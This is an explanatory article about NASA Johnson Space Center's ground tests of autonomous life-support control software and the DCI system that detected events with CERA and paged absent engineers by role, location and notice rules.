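# Keeping absent human supervisors informed about autonomous life-support and habitat systems

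## Life-support tests that no longer needed constant watching

Software can run the machinery that keeps air breathable and water drinkable on spacecraft and planetary bases for months with little help. A person is still responsible for setting the goals and stepping in when the software meets a fault it cannot clear, but leaves the minute-by-minute adjustments to the software. Engineers call this supervisory control. Between 1997 and 2005, a group at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston tested a demanding version of it on the ground. Software controlled life-support hardware day and night, while the control engineers responsible for the automated system spent most of their working time on other duties and were often in another building, at home or asleep. They had to learn of a fault, understand it and reach the hardware before the fault caused damage. For the first several years, they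 had little to help them beyond their own habit of checking on the system.

### The hardware and its control software

Regenerative life support turns waste back into what living things need, recovering oxygen from exhaled carbon dioxide and drinking water from urine and shower water. Its attraction for long missions is that it saves weight. In *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003) estimated that the water system then planned for the International Space Station would need roughly 3,000 pounds of filters, membranes and other consumables a year. They projected 250 pounds for the experimental system at Johnson.

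That water recovery system cleaned waste water through four subsystems. In the biological water processor, microbes consumed organic compounds and ammonia. A reverse osmosis unit then forced the water at high pressure through membranes that held back inorganic compounds, leaving a concentrated brine. The air evaporation system recovered more water from the brine by soaking it into a wick, blowing hot air across the wick and condensing the moisture. Finally, the post-processing system (PPS) removed the remaining traces of impurity with ion exchange resins and ultraviolet lamps. The system was designed to reduce total carbon from 600 milligrams per litre in the waste water to 20 after the microbes, 3 after the reverse osmosis and evaporation stages, and less than 0.5 at the end, compared with about 1.5 in typical household tap water.

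The control software, called 3T for its three tiers, came out of robotics. *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, 2005) describes each tier's job and pace. The skill manager runs on a cycle of about one second, driving individual pumps and valves and reading the sensors. The sequencer runs on a cycle of about 30 seconds and combines those actions into procedures. For example, to purge brine from the reverse osmosis unit, it starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump and turns the valves in a set order, checking the sensors as it goes. The planner runs on a cycle of a few minutes and schedules whole procedures so that there is enough oxygen, water and time for all of them. If an action does not have its intended effect, the sequencer tries another method. If no method works, it "safes" the hardware by putting it into a protected and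 usually halted state, and the planner can then make a new plan using whatever still runs.

### The 1997 gas-transfer test

3T's first long life-support test was in the autumn of 1997, when four people lived in a closed habitat for 91 days. It was the longest ground test of life support with humans in the United States up to then, according to *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III 90-day Test* (1998). Brasseaux, Graf and colleagues (1998) reported in *Performance of the Physicochemical Air Revitalization System* that machines renewed about 75% of the air. A wheat crop in a separate sealed chamber renewed the rest, roughly one crew member's share.

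The software moved gases between the chambers. It fed carbon dioxide to the wheat, drew off the oxygen the wheat produced and sent it to the crew. For part of the test, an incinerator also burned the crew's solid waste every fourth day. The incinerator needed its own oxygen, which the software began storing about a day ahead. Planting and harvesting, at intervals of 16 to 24 days, required further configuration changes. The software ran continuously for 74 days, from 6 October to 19 December.

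In earlier tests, staff watched the data closely, adjusted settings by hand and worked two eight-hour console shifts a day. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) compares this with 1997, when console work typically took six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each waste incineration and three for each planting and harvest. Two shifts a day come to at least 112 hours a week, assuming one person per shift. A 1997 week without incineration, planting or harvest therefore took about a fifteenth of the earlier console time, and a week with incinerations every fourth day took roughly 17 to 19 hours, or about a sixth. Bonasso and colleagues describe the earlier practice as three eight-hour shifts, which would make the reduction larger.

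These hours come from successive tests with different equipment, and they cover only the work of supporting the 3T software. Other life-support subsystems had no such automation and still needed people on site. The 1997 test rules also allowed monitoring and control only from the test control room, where managers could hear the alarm that the software sounded when it detected a condition that called for a person. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998), in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, called the new way of working "management by exception".

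### The water test of 2001–2002

The engineers could leave the building during the water test. No crew depended on the recycled water, which four subsystems produced from urine, shower water and hand-wash water donated by volunteers. The control engineers had proposed early on that the system should run unattended 95% of the time, partly to get their colleagues on the water team to start thinking about autonomy.

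A preliminary run with two subsystems in the spring of 2000 delayed the move to unattended operation. A failing power supply kept resetting the control computers, and each reset stopped the pumps that fed the biological water processor, whose microbes could survive only five or six hours without circulating feed water. When a reset came after the last evening check, at about 11 pm, staff arrived in the morning to find the colonies destroyed. Regrowing them after the first loss took two weeks. The water team put people on watch around the clock, and kept them there even after the control engineers had replaced the power supply, until the software caught a real hardware failure, a broken pump, on its own. The team did not allow fully unattended running until February 2001, and it then continued until 15 April 2002.

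The software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75%. In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues give the same percentage for the whole year from spring 2001 to spring 2002, but 6,768 hours is only 282 days, close to the time between the test's restart in March 2001 and its formal end on 25 December. Either way, this is a strong result for experimental hardware that had to stop about 25 times.

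The timing of the failures also mattered, and a percentage of hours does not show it. About every six weeks, a faulty data packet made the sequencer stop reading messages. The messages piled up, and about an hour later the message server crashed along with the skill managers, leaving each pump and valve at its last setting. Bonasso and colleagues write that this "inevitably" happened between the 11 pm check and the arrival of the laboratory staff about six hours later. Two of these failures damaged equipment. In one, a pump ran its tank dry and pushed air into the ion exchange beds of the PPS, which staff then had to repack by hand. In the other, the reverse osmosis unit drew air into its membranes and ruined them.

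The remedy was a watchdog timer in each skill manager. If five minutes passed without a message from the sequencer, the skill manager safed its own subsystem. This protected the hardware from network failures for the rest of the test. The timer did not alert an engineer, so a subsystem that safed itself at midnight could sit idle until somebody checked it.

### From watching to looking in

Each week, one control engineer was responsible for checking on the system. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) describes the roles as they had settled by the next water test. The Prime was on call for the week and handled whatever the automation could not. The Backup took over when the Prime was unavailable. The control engineers rotated through these two roles weekly. The person who knew the system and its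 control software best served permanently as Coordinator.

Accounts of the old checking routine differ. In the 2002 article, the Prime checked three to four times a day, including weekends, while Bonasso and colleagues describe a duty roster with a check every six hours. The 2005 paper by Schreckenghost and colleagues describes a manual check every three to four hours. In the 2004 account, the Prime kept the monitoring displays up while in the office and tried to look every four hours throughout the day when away. The accounts may differ because of loose recollection or because practice varied between tests. In all of them, the night was left uncovered, and the microbes could survive without feed for about one night.

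The engineer began each check by looking at schematic diagrams of the system's current state. If something looked wrong, he turned to tables of logged data, which he could also reach from home over a dial-up connection or a web page. If he still could not tell what was wrong, or if the system needed a reset, he had to travel to the laboratory, because security concerns had kept the team from trying remote commands. The displays sounded an alarm when they lost their data connection, but this helped only someone sitting near one. The Prime was on call overnight, but a person had to notice a problem first because no automatic system detected problems and called him.

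The logs also had gaps. The reverse osmosis unit periodically cleaned its membranes by running water backwards through them. These cleaning cycles were often missing from the data logs because they took no more than four minutes and the system logged data every five. To count them, an engineer would have had to search days of the sequencer's own tracking logs, so the control team wrote a small program to detect the cycles.

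### Awareness and skill at a distance

The absent engineer lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In Endsley's definition, which the Johnson group adopted, this means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the biological water processor, for example, water flowed through eight sets of coiled tubes lined with microbes. An engineer with good situation awareness would notice the pressure rising in the tubes, recognise that microbial growth was narrowing them, and foresee that if one clogged, the extra flow through the others could tear healthy growth off their walls.

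People at a console pick up much of this without trying. Schreckenghost and colleagues argued in 2002 that engineers lose it when they work at a distance, including the knowledge of how the system normally behaves, which they need as background when something abnormal happens. In *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* (2004), Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues wrote that a key lesson of the tests was that engineers needed help fitting supervision around their "other" job.

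Another concern is that engineers who seldom handle faults get little practice, yet the faults that reach them are the ones the automation could not deal with. Bainbridge (1983) had made this point about industrial process control two decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. Taking over a process requires manual control skill, which deteriorates without use, and diagnosing a fault requires cognitive skill. Studies she cites found that experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target.

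The Johnson group raised the loss of fault-handling skill as a possibility to design against, but did not claim to have measured it. Their experience in the water test indirectly fits the concern. Pressure sensors, flow meters and a blower degraded slowly over the months, with intermittent symptoms, and at first neither the control engineers nor the water team could tell whether a problem lay in hardware or software. They took about six months to learn each subsystem well enough to tell more easily. Someone who checks the system three times a day, one week in several, would presumably take longer.

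### Work that stayed with people

People still had to do some jobs. Engineers calibrated sensors manually, first taking each one offline so that the software would not act on its false readings. In the 1997 test, they restarted the incinerator's software and reconnected its data links before each burn, and transferred data logs to a central computer three times a week. They also tuned the control strategies as they learned how the biological systems behaved, suspending the automatic strategy while they entered new control actions. Staff also had to deal with computer, network and data-acquisition faults. When nutrient leaching killed part of the wheat crop, they had to plant extra wheat and rebalance the nutrients.

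The split between manual and automatic work could change during a test, as it did with microbial clogs in the biological water processor. Staff at first cleared its tubes by raising the airflow through each one for several minutes, which stripped off a layer of growth. As the colonies matured, the tubes needed this more often, and people had to come in at night and at weekends. When they forgot or came late, a tube clogged. About midway through the test, the engineer in charge of that subsystem asked whether 3T could take over. The control team wrote a scheduler that compared the pressure in each tube with its limit once an hour and picked the tube most in need of clearing. By the end of the last test run, it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night. Then air alone stopped being enough for a few tubes, and staff went back to cleaning a filter and opening valves by hand.

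### The DCI System

The group built the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) System for this pattern of long quiet stretches and occasional urgent work. *Aiding Supervision of Automated Life Support Systems* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and Hudson, 2005) describes its purpose as helping people supervise and use control automation while working away from the hardware. DCI gave each engineer a liaison agent, a program that tracked that person's role, location and tasks and used this information to filter notices. Other components detected important events, stored summaries of what had happened and assigned repair work. The group had a first prototype by 2002 and put DCI into operation in Johnson's Water Research Facility on 28 January 2004, with the PPS as the only system to supervise. DCI stayed in use until the PPS test ended in January 2005. During that year, the Prime relied on DCI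 to contact him instead of checking the displays every few hours as he had before.

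## Detecting events that matter to a person

Before DCI could page the Prime at home, it had to find the few telemetry changes he needed to know about. The water recovery system had about 200 sensors and actuators across its four subsystems. If each one logged a value every five minutes, they would produce roughly 115,000 values over a weekend.

The schematic diagrams that the engineers opened first on each check hid this volume by showing only the latest readings. Fitzgerald, Firby and colleagues (2004), in *Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring*, attribute this to a standard way of building user interfaces, in which the screen more or less mirrors the system's current state. Such a screen suits someone who watches it all day. But an engineer who opens it on Monday morning and sees four running subsystems cannot tell that all four stood idle for ten hours on Sunday.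 If one subsystem has stopped, he cannot tell whether it has failed or will restart by itself in a few minutes. He needs the system's recent history and some idea of what should happen next to work this out.

The logs contain the history but are very hard to read. An extract from the reverse osmosis unit's log for 23 May 2001 lists times about five minutes apart, each followed by a row of numbers such as 15121, 12470 and 247. No entry has a label such as "start", "stop" or "fault". The engineer has to know which readings change when the unit goes into its safe state, and then look for that change. To find out whether all four subsystems stopped together, he has to search four logs, because each subsystem recorded its data separately and at different times.

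DCI used two programs for this search. The Event Detection Assistant (EDA) detected simple events, such as a reading that crossed a limit. The Complex Event Recognition Architecture (CERA) detected patterns of events that unfolded over minutes or hours.

### The Event Detection Assistant

The EDA was a library of matching functions that ran against incoming data. Some compared a reading with a threshold, and others were triggers that produced an event when a simple condition became true. The data could come directly from the hardware or from other software that had already interpreted it.

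The 3T control software was one of those sources. It detected far more cautions and warnings than an absent engineer would want to read. Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2005 that the EDA received all of them but passed only those designated "critical" on to DCI's users. The EDA did no diagnosis here, so it relied on somebody having already marked the right warnings as critical.

Each detected event went out as a message in XML, a text format with labelled fields. A message had ten fields: an identifier, a timestamp, a category, a subject, an urgency, an importance, a body, a sender, a list of receivers and a response time. Urgency meant how quickly to inform the user, and importance meant how critical the information was. The body always contained text, and could also name the physical system or software agent concerned, give the class of caution or warning, report a change in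 a user's status, or contain the structure of a whole situation with its component events. Messages used shared vocabularies for physical systems, types of event and classes of warning, so programs could compare them without interpreting free text.

CERA produced messages in the same format. The developers could therefore connect another detector to DCI by having it write such messages, and by adding terms to the vocabularies if the detector covered a new kind of equipment. They connected a rule-based program, the Intelligent Briefing Response Assistant, this way. Events from all detectors went to each user's liaison agent, which applied its notice specifications to decide whether that user should see them.

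A threshold can show that the PPS has stopped, but the readings are the same in two different cases. The PPS alone may have stopped for 15 minutes, or it may have gone into its safe state along with everything else because the control system lost contact with the hardware. Only the second case may need an engineer at the laboratory. To tell them apart, a program has to check what happened before and what the other subsystems did.

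### How CERA describes a pattern

I/NET, a company in Kalamazoo, Michigan, developed CERA with NASA small-business research funding. One of its designers, James Firby, had earlier created the task-sequencing system that 3T's middle tier used. CERA's method comes from language processing. It recognises a situation from the order and grouping of events, much as a parser recognises a sentence from the order and grouping of its words.

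*Complex Event Recognition Architecture*, a NASA technical summary (Fitzgerald and Firby, 2009), describes patterns that combine events from several data streams through "and", "or" and "not". The architecture's basic unit is the recogniser, which consists of a pattern and an action to perform once the pattern is complete. One published recogniser lists four events, the safing of each of the four water subsystems. When all four have occurred, it signals a new event, "all-safed". Other recognisers can use that event in their own patterns without referring to the underlying readings, and patterns can build on one another in this way to any depth.

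The main kinds of pattern are as follows. The last three examples are illustrations and did not come from the project.

| Pattern | When it is complete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | A single specified event occurs | The control software loses contact with the hardware |
| One-of | Any one of several events occurs | Either air flow or water pressure drops in the PPS |
| All | Every listed event has occurred, in any order | All four subsystems have gone into their safe states |
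| In-order | The listed events occur in the given order | Contact is lost, and then all four subsystems go into their safe states |
| Within | An event takes less than a set time from start to finish | A full shutdown takes less than 15 minutes |
| Without | An event falls entirely before or entirely after a set interval | A pump stops outside a planned maintenance period |
| Interval relation | Two events have a given relation in time | Air flow is low during a restart |

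An in-order pattern can match even when other events arrive before or between its steps. Suppose a recogniser needs A, B and C in that order, and the events arrive as B, A, C, B, C. It ignores the first B because it still needs A, ignores the first C because it needs B, and completes on the last C. If it didn't ignore these events, any unrelated reading between two steps would break the match, and the water system produced unrelated readings all the time.

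The name "without" is also misleading, because the pattern requires the event to happen outside the interval and does not detect that something is missing. If the event overlaps the interval, the recogniser becomes "futile", CERA's term for a recogniser that can no longer complete.

These time-based patterns work because an event in CERA can have a start and a finish. A shutdown that begins at 03:56 and ends at 04:09 is one 13-minute event, so it would satisfy a "within" pattern of 15 minutes but not one of 10. To relate two such events, CERA uses a scheme that the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983, which distinguishes thirteen possible relations between two time intervals. For example, one interval can end before the other begins, overlap it, or fall inside it.

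In "all" and "in-order" patterns, a later event can also cancel part of a match. CERA's designers call this contravention. Suppose a recogniser needs all four subsystems to be in their safe states, and the reverse osmosis unit enters its safe state but restarts before the others have stopped. The restart contravenes the earlier event, so the unit has to stop again before the pattern can complete. A programmer has to define these conflicts for CERA by writing a test that compares two events and returns true if one undoes the other.

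An unfinished match can also be useful. If two of the four subsystems have gone into their safe states, the recogniser is half complete, and an engineer can see that a general shutdown may be under way and that the other two subsystems should follow. Fitzgerald and colleagues count this as prediction, though it is limited because the pattern lists the remaining events without estimating how likely they are or how long they will take.

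### Building up to a loss of communication

Fitzgerald and colleagues demonstrated CERA on stored logs from the water recovery system. They chose a recurring fault in which the link between 3T's sequencer and the hardware failed. This left the hardware without instructions, so each subsystem had to shut down safely and restart after the link recovered. Identifying this sequence of events from raw readings required recognisers at several levels.

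At the lowest level, each subsystem had one recogniser, which received every measurement record as it arrived. It stored the values in case a later summary needed them, then checked for a change into or out of the safe state and for a stop or restart. The NASA engineers supplied the rules for these checks. For example, the PPS was in its safe state if one reading was below 1.4, another was below 200 and a third was zero. The first two limits match the ones Schreckenghost and colleagues later gave for the water pressure and air flow entering the PPS.

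Another recogniser detected when the control software lost contact with the hardware. During a loss, the log recorded messages giving the number of seconds since contact had stopped. On the first message, the recogniser subtracted those seconds from the current time to find when the loss had begun. It then started saving telemetry and signalled a change of status. It ignored further messages of the same kind until the status returned to normal, so each failure produced only one event.

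The next level used only these cleaned-up events. A "loss situation" was a loss of communication followed by the safing of all four subsystems in any order. A "loss-and-recovery situation" added the restart of all four. When either pattern was complete, CERA put the saved data into an XML message and sent it to the rest of the monitoring system.

The designers could have merged some of these steps, but they kept them separate so that the messy work of interpreting particular sensors stayed at the lowest level and the upper patterns read almost like an English description of the fault. Engineers can also question a conclusion, because they can see which lower-level events it is based on.

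### The replay

The published transcript of one run covers 15 hours, from 00:49 to 15:49, and begins with three brief stoppages. The reverse osmosis unit stopped at 00:49 and the PPS at 00:55, and both were running again by 01:14. The air evaporation system was down from 02:10 to 02:14. CERA recorded all three, but none advanced the loss pattern, which must begin with a loss of communication, so an engineer relying on that pattern would not have been woken.

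The link failed at 03:56, and CERA recognised the loss at 04:02. The reverse osmosis unit and the air evaporation system were in their safe states at 04:04, the biological water processor at 04:05 and the PPS at 04:09. The loss situation was then complete, and CERA dated it from 03:56. The order in which the four subsystems stopped means little, because if each recorded its readings only every five minutes, it could have stopped several minutes before the next record showed it.

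The subsystems began to restart at 14:32:

| Time | What happened | Subsystems counted as restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The air evaporation system and the biological water processor started | Air evaporation, biological |
| 14:48 | The reverse osmosis unit started and the air evaporation system stopped | Biological, reverse osmosis |
| 14:50 | The PPS started | Biological, reverse osmosis, PPS |
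| 14:52 | The air evaporation system started again | All four |

By 14:50, the log contained a start for every subsystem. A recogniser that only checked for these starts would have reported a full recovery then, even though the air evaporation system was stopped. In CERA, the stop at 14:48 contravened the start at 14:32, so the pattern stayed incomplete until the second start at 14:52. If the air evaporation system had failed permanently at 14:48, the simpler recogniser would have falsely reported a full recovery.

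At 15:44, the air evaporation system stopped again, for five minutes. This did not change the completed event, which covers 03:56 to 14:52. An engineer who reads such an event later still has to check a current display before deciding whether to act.

Fitzgerald and colleagues do not explain why the system stayed down for more than ten hours. CERA was reading stored logs, and nobody was waiting for its notices, so the length of the outage is not evidence that an engineer missed one. It also does not show how much sooner a notice would have brought somebody to the laboratory.

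The replay shows how much reading such a program can save. The lowest recognisers had already reduced the measurements to starts, stops and changes of status, but the transcript still had 41 lines, even after it was shortened for printing. Three of those lines, the loss, the loss situation and the loss-and-recovery situation, contained most of what an engineer needed to know about the night.

CERA was also fast enough to keep up with incoming events. On a 700 MHz Windows 2000 computer with 256 megabytes of memory, it processed two days of data, 2,346 events, in 3.55 seconds, or about 1.5 milliseconds per event. The events had arrived every 74 seconds on average, close to the rate expected if four subsystems each sent a record every five minutes. Even if each subsystem had sent a record every second, processing would have taken less than 1% of the computer's time, assuming the same patterns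 and the same time per event.

Speed was therefore probably not the obstacle. Accuracy is harder to judge, because the demonstration tested CERA on a known kind of fault with patterns written to find it, and Fitzgerald and colleagues do not report how many situations CERA missed or recognised wrongly.

### Experts must write the patterns

CERA recognises only events that someone has defined. The definition of a normal PPS startup, for example, is a pattern of three events in order: the air and water flows start, the first ultraviolet lamp comes on, and the flow of incoming air increases. Its author had to know what a healthy startup looks like and write a separate recogniser for each event.

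The person who writes an event definition also has to foresee the different ways the event can happen. In the replay, the rule for PPS safing required both low water pressure and low air flow. The definition Schreckenghost and colleagues described in 2005 accepted either one. Requiring both signs can delay the notice to the engineer if one follows the other slowly, or prevent it altogether if a sensor sticks. Accepting either is faster but makes false alarms more likely.

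Throughout the PPS test of 2004–2005, the team modified these definitions and wrote new ones for both CERA and the EDA, as the engineers changed their minds about what they wanted to see or changed how they ran the test. The team also had to correct errors in the detection software, including bugs in CERA. Schreckenghost and colleagues call these adjustments minor, but the people who could make them worked alongside the engineers at Johnson. A crew far from Earth would not have those people nearby.

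The difficulty extends beyond NASA. In 2014, Margara, Cugola and Tamburrelli argued in *Learning From the Past* that the complexity of writing rules was limiting the spread of event-detection software, and they proposed generating the rules automatically.

CERA produces no event for a fault that fits none of its patterns. The EDA partly filled this gap, because any warning that 3T marked as critical still reached DCI. But 3T's warnings were also written by people who had tried to foresee what could go wrong. A fault that nobody had foreseen would be detected only when its effects met a condition that someone had written. In the 2001–2002 water test, for example, corrupted data packets crashed the control software. Nobody had expected this cause, but CERA could have recognised its effect, a broken link to the hardware.

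A pattern can also match the data correctly and still mislead. In the first months of live use, DCI reported three losses of communication, but two of them, on 25 February and 7 April 2004, were false alarms. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that when the Coordinator worked on the control system in the Water Research Facility, the data could look like a loss of communication and did not show that he had caused it. The Prime learned to check where the Coordinator was before responding, and to telephone him if he was in the facility.

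### When data arrive late or out of order

In the replay, CERA read its events from a file, with their times already recorded. In live use, the events came over a network from programs on several computers and did not always arrive in the order they happened. *Lessons Learned: Automated Event Recognition in Distributed Data Environments*, published in the 2006 collection *What Went Wrong and Why* by AAAI, a scientific association for artificial intelligence, describes this problem and draws on a year and a half of event recognition in the Water Research Facility. The problem arises because a program recognises a sequence by taking events one after another, while a distributed system produces them in parallel.

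For example, suppose that in the replay the message about the air evaporation system's stop at 14:48 had arrived three minutes late. At 14:50, CERA would have received a start message from every subsystem and no stop message to cancel any of them. It would have reported a full recovery a minute before the stop message arrived.

An in-order pattern can fail in the opposite way, by never completing. The link was lost at 03:56, but CERA did not signal the loss until 04:02. If the PPS had gone into its safe state at 04:00, the recogniser would have received that event while still waiting for a loss of communication, and would apparently have ignored it. The lower recognisers signalled only changes of state, so the PPS event would not have been sent again. The loss situation would then have stayed incomplete, missing the PPS, even though the events had happened in the right order. CERA subtracted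 the silent seconds, which corrected the recorded start of the loss but did not make the loss event arrive any earlier.

In the first months of deployment, the team set up a network time server to keep the same time on all the machines that DCI and the control system used. Without it, if two computers' clocks differed by a few minutes, a restart could have appeared to happen before the stop it followed. A common clock makes timestamps comparable, but messages can still be delayed.

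The team also found that when the server supplying data from the control software failed, it stopped every other DCI process in the same Java virtual machine, where most of DCI's programs ran. A fault in the data source could therefore disable much of the software meant to report faults. The team rewrote the connection so that DCI treated such a failure as an exception and kept its other processes running. A separate process recorded every event that DCI's components exchanged, in a new file each day, so the engineers could check what had arrived and when.

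Later software deals with late events more directly. *Handling out-of-order input arrival in CEP engines on the edge* (2025) describes an engine that can report a match at once and revise it if a late event changes the result. In one example, the engine looks for an event of type A, then one or more of type B, then one of type C, all within ten seconds. It first matches an A at second 9, Bs at seconds 11, 14 and 16, and a C at second 19. A B from second 12 then arrives late, and the engine replaces the match with one that includes it. To limit the work, the engine re-examines only the period when the late event could have affected a match. When late arrivals reach a set share of the input, 10% by default, it also starts waiting before it processes more of them.

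Revising a result causes more trouble when it has gone to a person than when it has gone to a program. A program can replace a faulty match in a fraction of a second, but an engineer who has been told that the system has recovered may have gone back to sleep, and one told that it has failed may already be driving to the laboratory. The loss situation in the replay took 13 minutes to unfold, so holding events for a minute to put them in order would have delayed the notice very little and avoided some of the corrections.

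## Choosing whom to notify, how urgently and by what channel

Each liaison agent filtered events for its user and worked out how soon and by what channel to deliver them, so CERA and the EDA did not need a list of who was on call. Early papers call these agents Ariel agents, after the spirit in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*.

The same message sometimes has to reach different people in different ways. Suppose DCI had been running live on the night of the link failure in the CERA replay, and CERA had signalled the loss of communication at 04:02, while all three control engineers were at home. The Prime has to wake up and deal with it. The Backup can sleep unless the Prime fails to respond and DCI reassigns the work. The Coordinator may only want to read about it in the morning.

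*Aiding Collaboration Among Humans and Complex Software Agents* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) describes liaison agents that each kept a model of their user's current activity, location, role, schedule and health. The agent's Notification Service compared each incoming message with the user's notice specifications. If a message matched, the service attached instructions for presenting it and passed it to the User Interface Service, which displayed it or sent it out. Agents also handled messages unrelated to the hardware, such as reminding a user to acknowledge a schedule change or telling other engineers' agents that the user had moved to another location.

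### Which events to pass on

A notice specification has two parts. The condition describes the events that the user should receive, and the directive describes how to present them.

A condition consists of one or more tests, which its author joins with "and" or "or". Each test names a property, a matching function and a value. Schreckenghost and colleagues published one in 2005 that picks out communication events:

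| Part of the test | Content in the published example |
|---|---|
| Property | The event's category |
| Matching function | Is the same as, or a subclass of |
| Value | Communication events in life support |

The matching function works because DCI's shared vocabularies were hierarchies. "Communication event" sat under "life-support event", which sat under more general categories. The loss at 04:02 would pass both this test and a broader test for any life-support event, while a low-flow warning would pass only the broader one. Other matching functions compared pieces of text, whole numbers or ranked values, so an author could presumably write a test such as "importance is at least medium". Properties could describe the user as well as the event, so a test could also check a person's role or location.

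Broad tests cover new kinds of event without a new rule, provided that someone has put the new kind in the right place in the hierarchy, but they also let through more notices that the user does not need. Narrow tests can hold back notices that the user does need. The agent passed on an event only if a condition matched, so the user would not be told about an event in a category that no rule covered, even when CERA had recognised it correctly.

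### How to present a notice

The directive sets three things: latency, attention and channel.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Immediate | Present the notice without delay |
| | Deferred | Present it when the user is available |
| | Archive | Store it for viewing at any time |
| Attention | Primary | Present it emphatically, so that the user turns to it |
| | Secondary | Make the user aware of it without distracting him |
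| | No shift | Leave it in the background |
| Channel | Display | Show it in DCI's notice viewer if the user is logged in |
| | Queue | Hold it for the viewer until the user next logs in |
| | Email | Send it by email |
| | Pager | Page the user |

Latency and attention are separate settings because a notice can be prompt without being disruptive. For example, news that a tank of water has been processed could appear at once on the Prime's screen as a small change to an icon. Martin and colleagues describe a prototype that kept a toolbar visible in a small part of the screen for this purpose. An urgent repair task made its schedule icon flash and play a sound, while less pressing notices only changed an icon's appearance. For a pager message, the User Interface Service could convert the latency and attention settings into an urgency code.

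The Notification Service used the urgency recorded in the event message when it set latency and attention, so whoever wrote the event definition influenced how forcefully DCI would interrupt somebody. If that person gave a serious fault a low urgency, DCI might present it too quietly even if the notice specification was well written.

A directive could also choose a channel according to whether the user was logged in. In an example from Schreckenghost and colleagues, a directive to shift the user's attention immediately shows the notice on the DCI display if the user is online. If the user is offline, it sends a page and also leaves the notice in the queue, which has room for more detail than a pager.

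### When several rules match

One event could match several specifications, because some were broader than others and one person could hold more than one role. The Notification Service then combined the directives of the matching specifications, using the most salient latency, the most salient attention setting and every channel that any of them listed.

The following example is illustrative and does not reproduce rules from the water test. The Prime is offline when the loss of communication arrives at 04:02, and two rules match:

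| | Latency | Attention | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for any life-support event | Deferred | Secondary | Queue |
| Rule for a loss of communication when the user is the Prime | Immediate | Primary | Pager |
| Combined directive | Immediate | Primary | Queue and pager |

The Prime's pager sounds at once, and the full notice is waiting when he logs in. The Backup's agent receives the same message, but only the first rule matches, so her copy stays in the queue until morning. The 2003 prototype distinguished between the two engineers in much the same way. The Prime's agent displayed an important anomaly prominently, while the Backup's agent only logged it so that she could continue her current task.

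When rules conflict, the louder setting always applies, so somebody who adds a quiet rule for routine events cannot accidentally silence an existing rule that pages the Prime. The order of the rules does not matter.

The drawback is that one rule cannot make an exception to another. Suppose the engineers wanted no pages about one subsystem while its hardware was under repair. A new rule that sent those notices to the archive would have no effect as long as the paging rule still matched, so they would have to change the paging rule's condition. A single rule with too broad a condition could also wake someone night after night, even if many other rules sent the same events to less urgent channels.

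Combining latency and attention separately can also have unintended results. One rule might specify an immediate notice in the background, while another specifies an emphatic notice once the user is free. The combined directive is immediate and emphatic, so it interrupts the user while they are busy, which both rules were meant to avoid.

### Rules that followed the role

DCI attached its organisational rules to roles. At each weekly handover, an engineer's liaison agent loaded the notice specifications for his new role. DCI then paged the new Prime first about problems, and also notified him of normal progress and wear, such as when a tank of water was completed or the PPS's ion exchange beds became less effective.

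This suited a team in which responsibilities did not overlap. *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2002) describes the design as intended for "loosely coordinated" groups. Several people or programs might be able to fill a role, but only one held it at a time. An event for the Prime therefore had one obvious recipient, and the other engineers could leave it to him.

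Commercial notification products of the period could also page people remotely. Schreckenghost and colleagues name two, JobMon and Topper, and contrast their fixed routing with DCI, which routed notices by people's current roles and locations. With fixed routing, someone would have had to edit the recipient list at every handover.

DCI still depended on someone recording the handover correctly. During deployment, the team gave the Coordinator a simple interface for starting the planner remotely, which he used mainly to build a new plan when the weekly roles changed. If the liaison agents had not received a role change, the page would have gone to last week's Prime, and the new Prime would have slept through the fault.

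### Estimating whether someone could be reached

To choose between a screen and a pager, DCI had to estimate what its developers called user presence, meaning where someone was and whether they were online. The prototype described it with labels such as "Available-Remote-Online". In 2004, after deployment had begun, Schreckenghost and colleagues reported that they had reduced the scheme to three categories (online, local and remote) because these were easy for users to understand and for other parts of DCI to use.

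The agent used computer logins to track whether an engineer was online and where he was. When he logged in, the agent marked him as online and matched the computer to the nearest place on a list, such as an office or the laboratory. When he logged out of his last active session, or that session timed out, the agent marked him as offline. If he had logged in at several places, the agent used the location of his latest login. The developers were also working on satellite positioning in 2003, but the system they described after deployment relied on logins.

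A display for the whole group used the same information. In one published view, an engineer's picture is greyed out next to the location of his office in Building 32. He had recently been logged in there but was no longer online. The display could not show whether he was still in the office, in a meeting or on his way home.

Logins are better evidence of where a computer is than of what a person is doing. Someone who leaves a session open and goes to lunch still counts as online until the session times out, and a notice sent only to that screen will go unread while they are away. Someone who is offline may be asleep beside a pager, or awake with the pager in another room. The team also found errors in DCI's location tracking during live use.

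The team sent notices of critical anomalies through several channels, such as email and pager, because they could not tell which ones an offline engineer could receive. This raises the chance that a notice gets through, but by less than the number of channels suggests. If an engineer is asleep at 04:02 with his pager off, he probably won't see an email until he gets up.

### Organisational rules and personal preferences

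An engineer could add personal notice preferences, but these preferences could not override or weaken the organisation's rules. The rules encoded the communication protocols that people learn in mission training, including who must tell whom about what. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted the organisation that manages the team, which for astronauts might be NASA's crew office, to define and maintain them.

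The restriction makes sense because other people also depend on the Prime being notified. The Backup and the Coordinator can ignore the system at night because they expect DCI to contact the Prime. If the Prime could turn off pages after midnight to sleep, his colleagues would lose a protection they were relying on, and they might not find out until the next morning.

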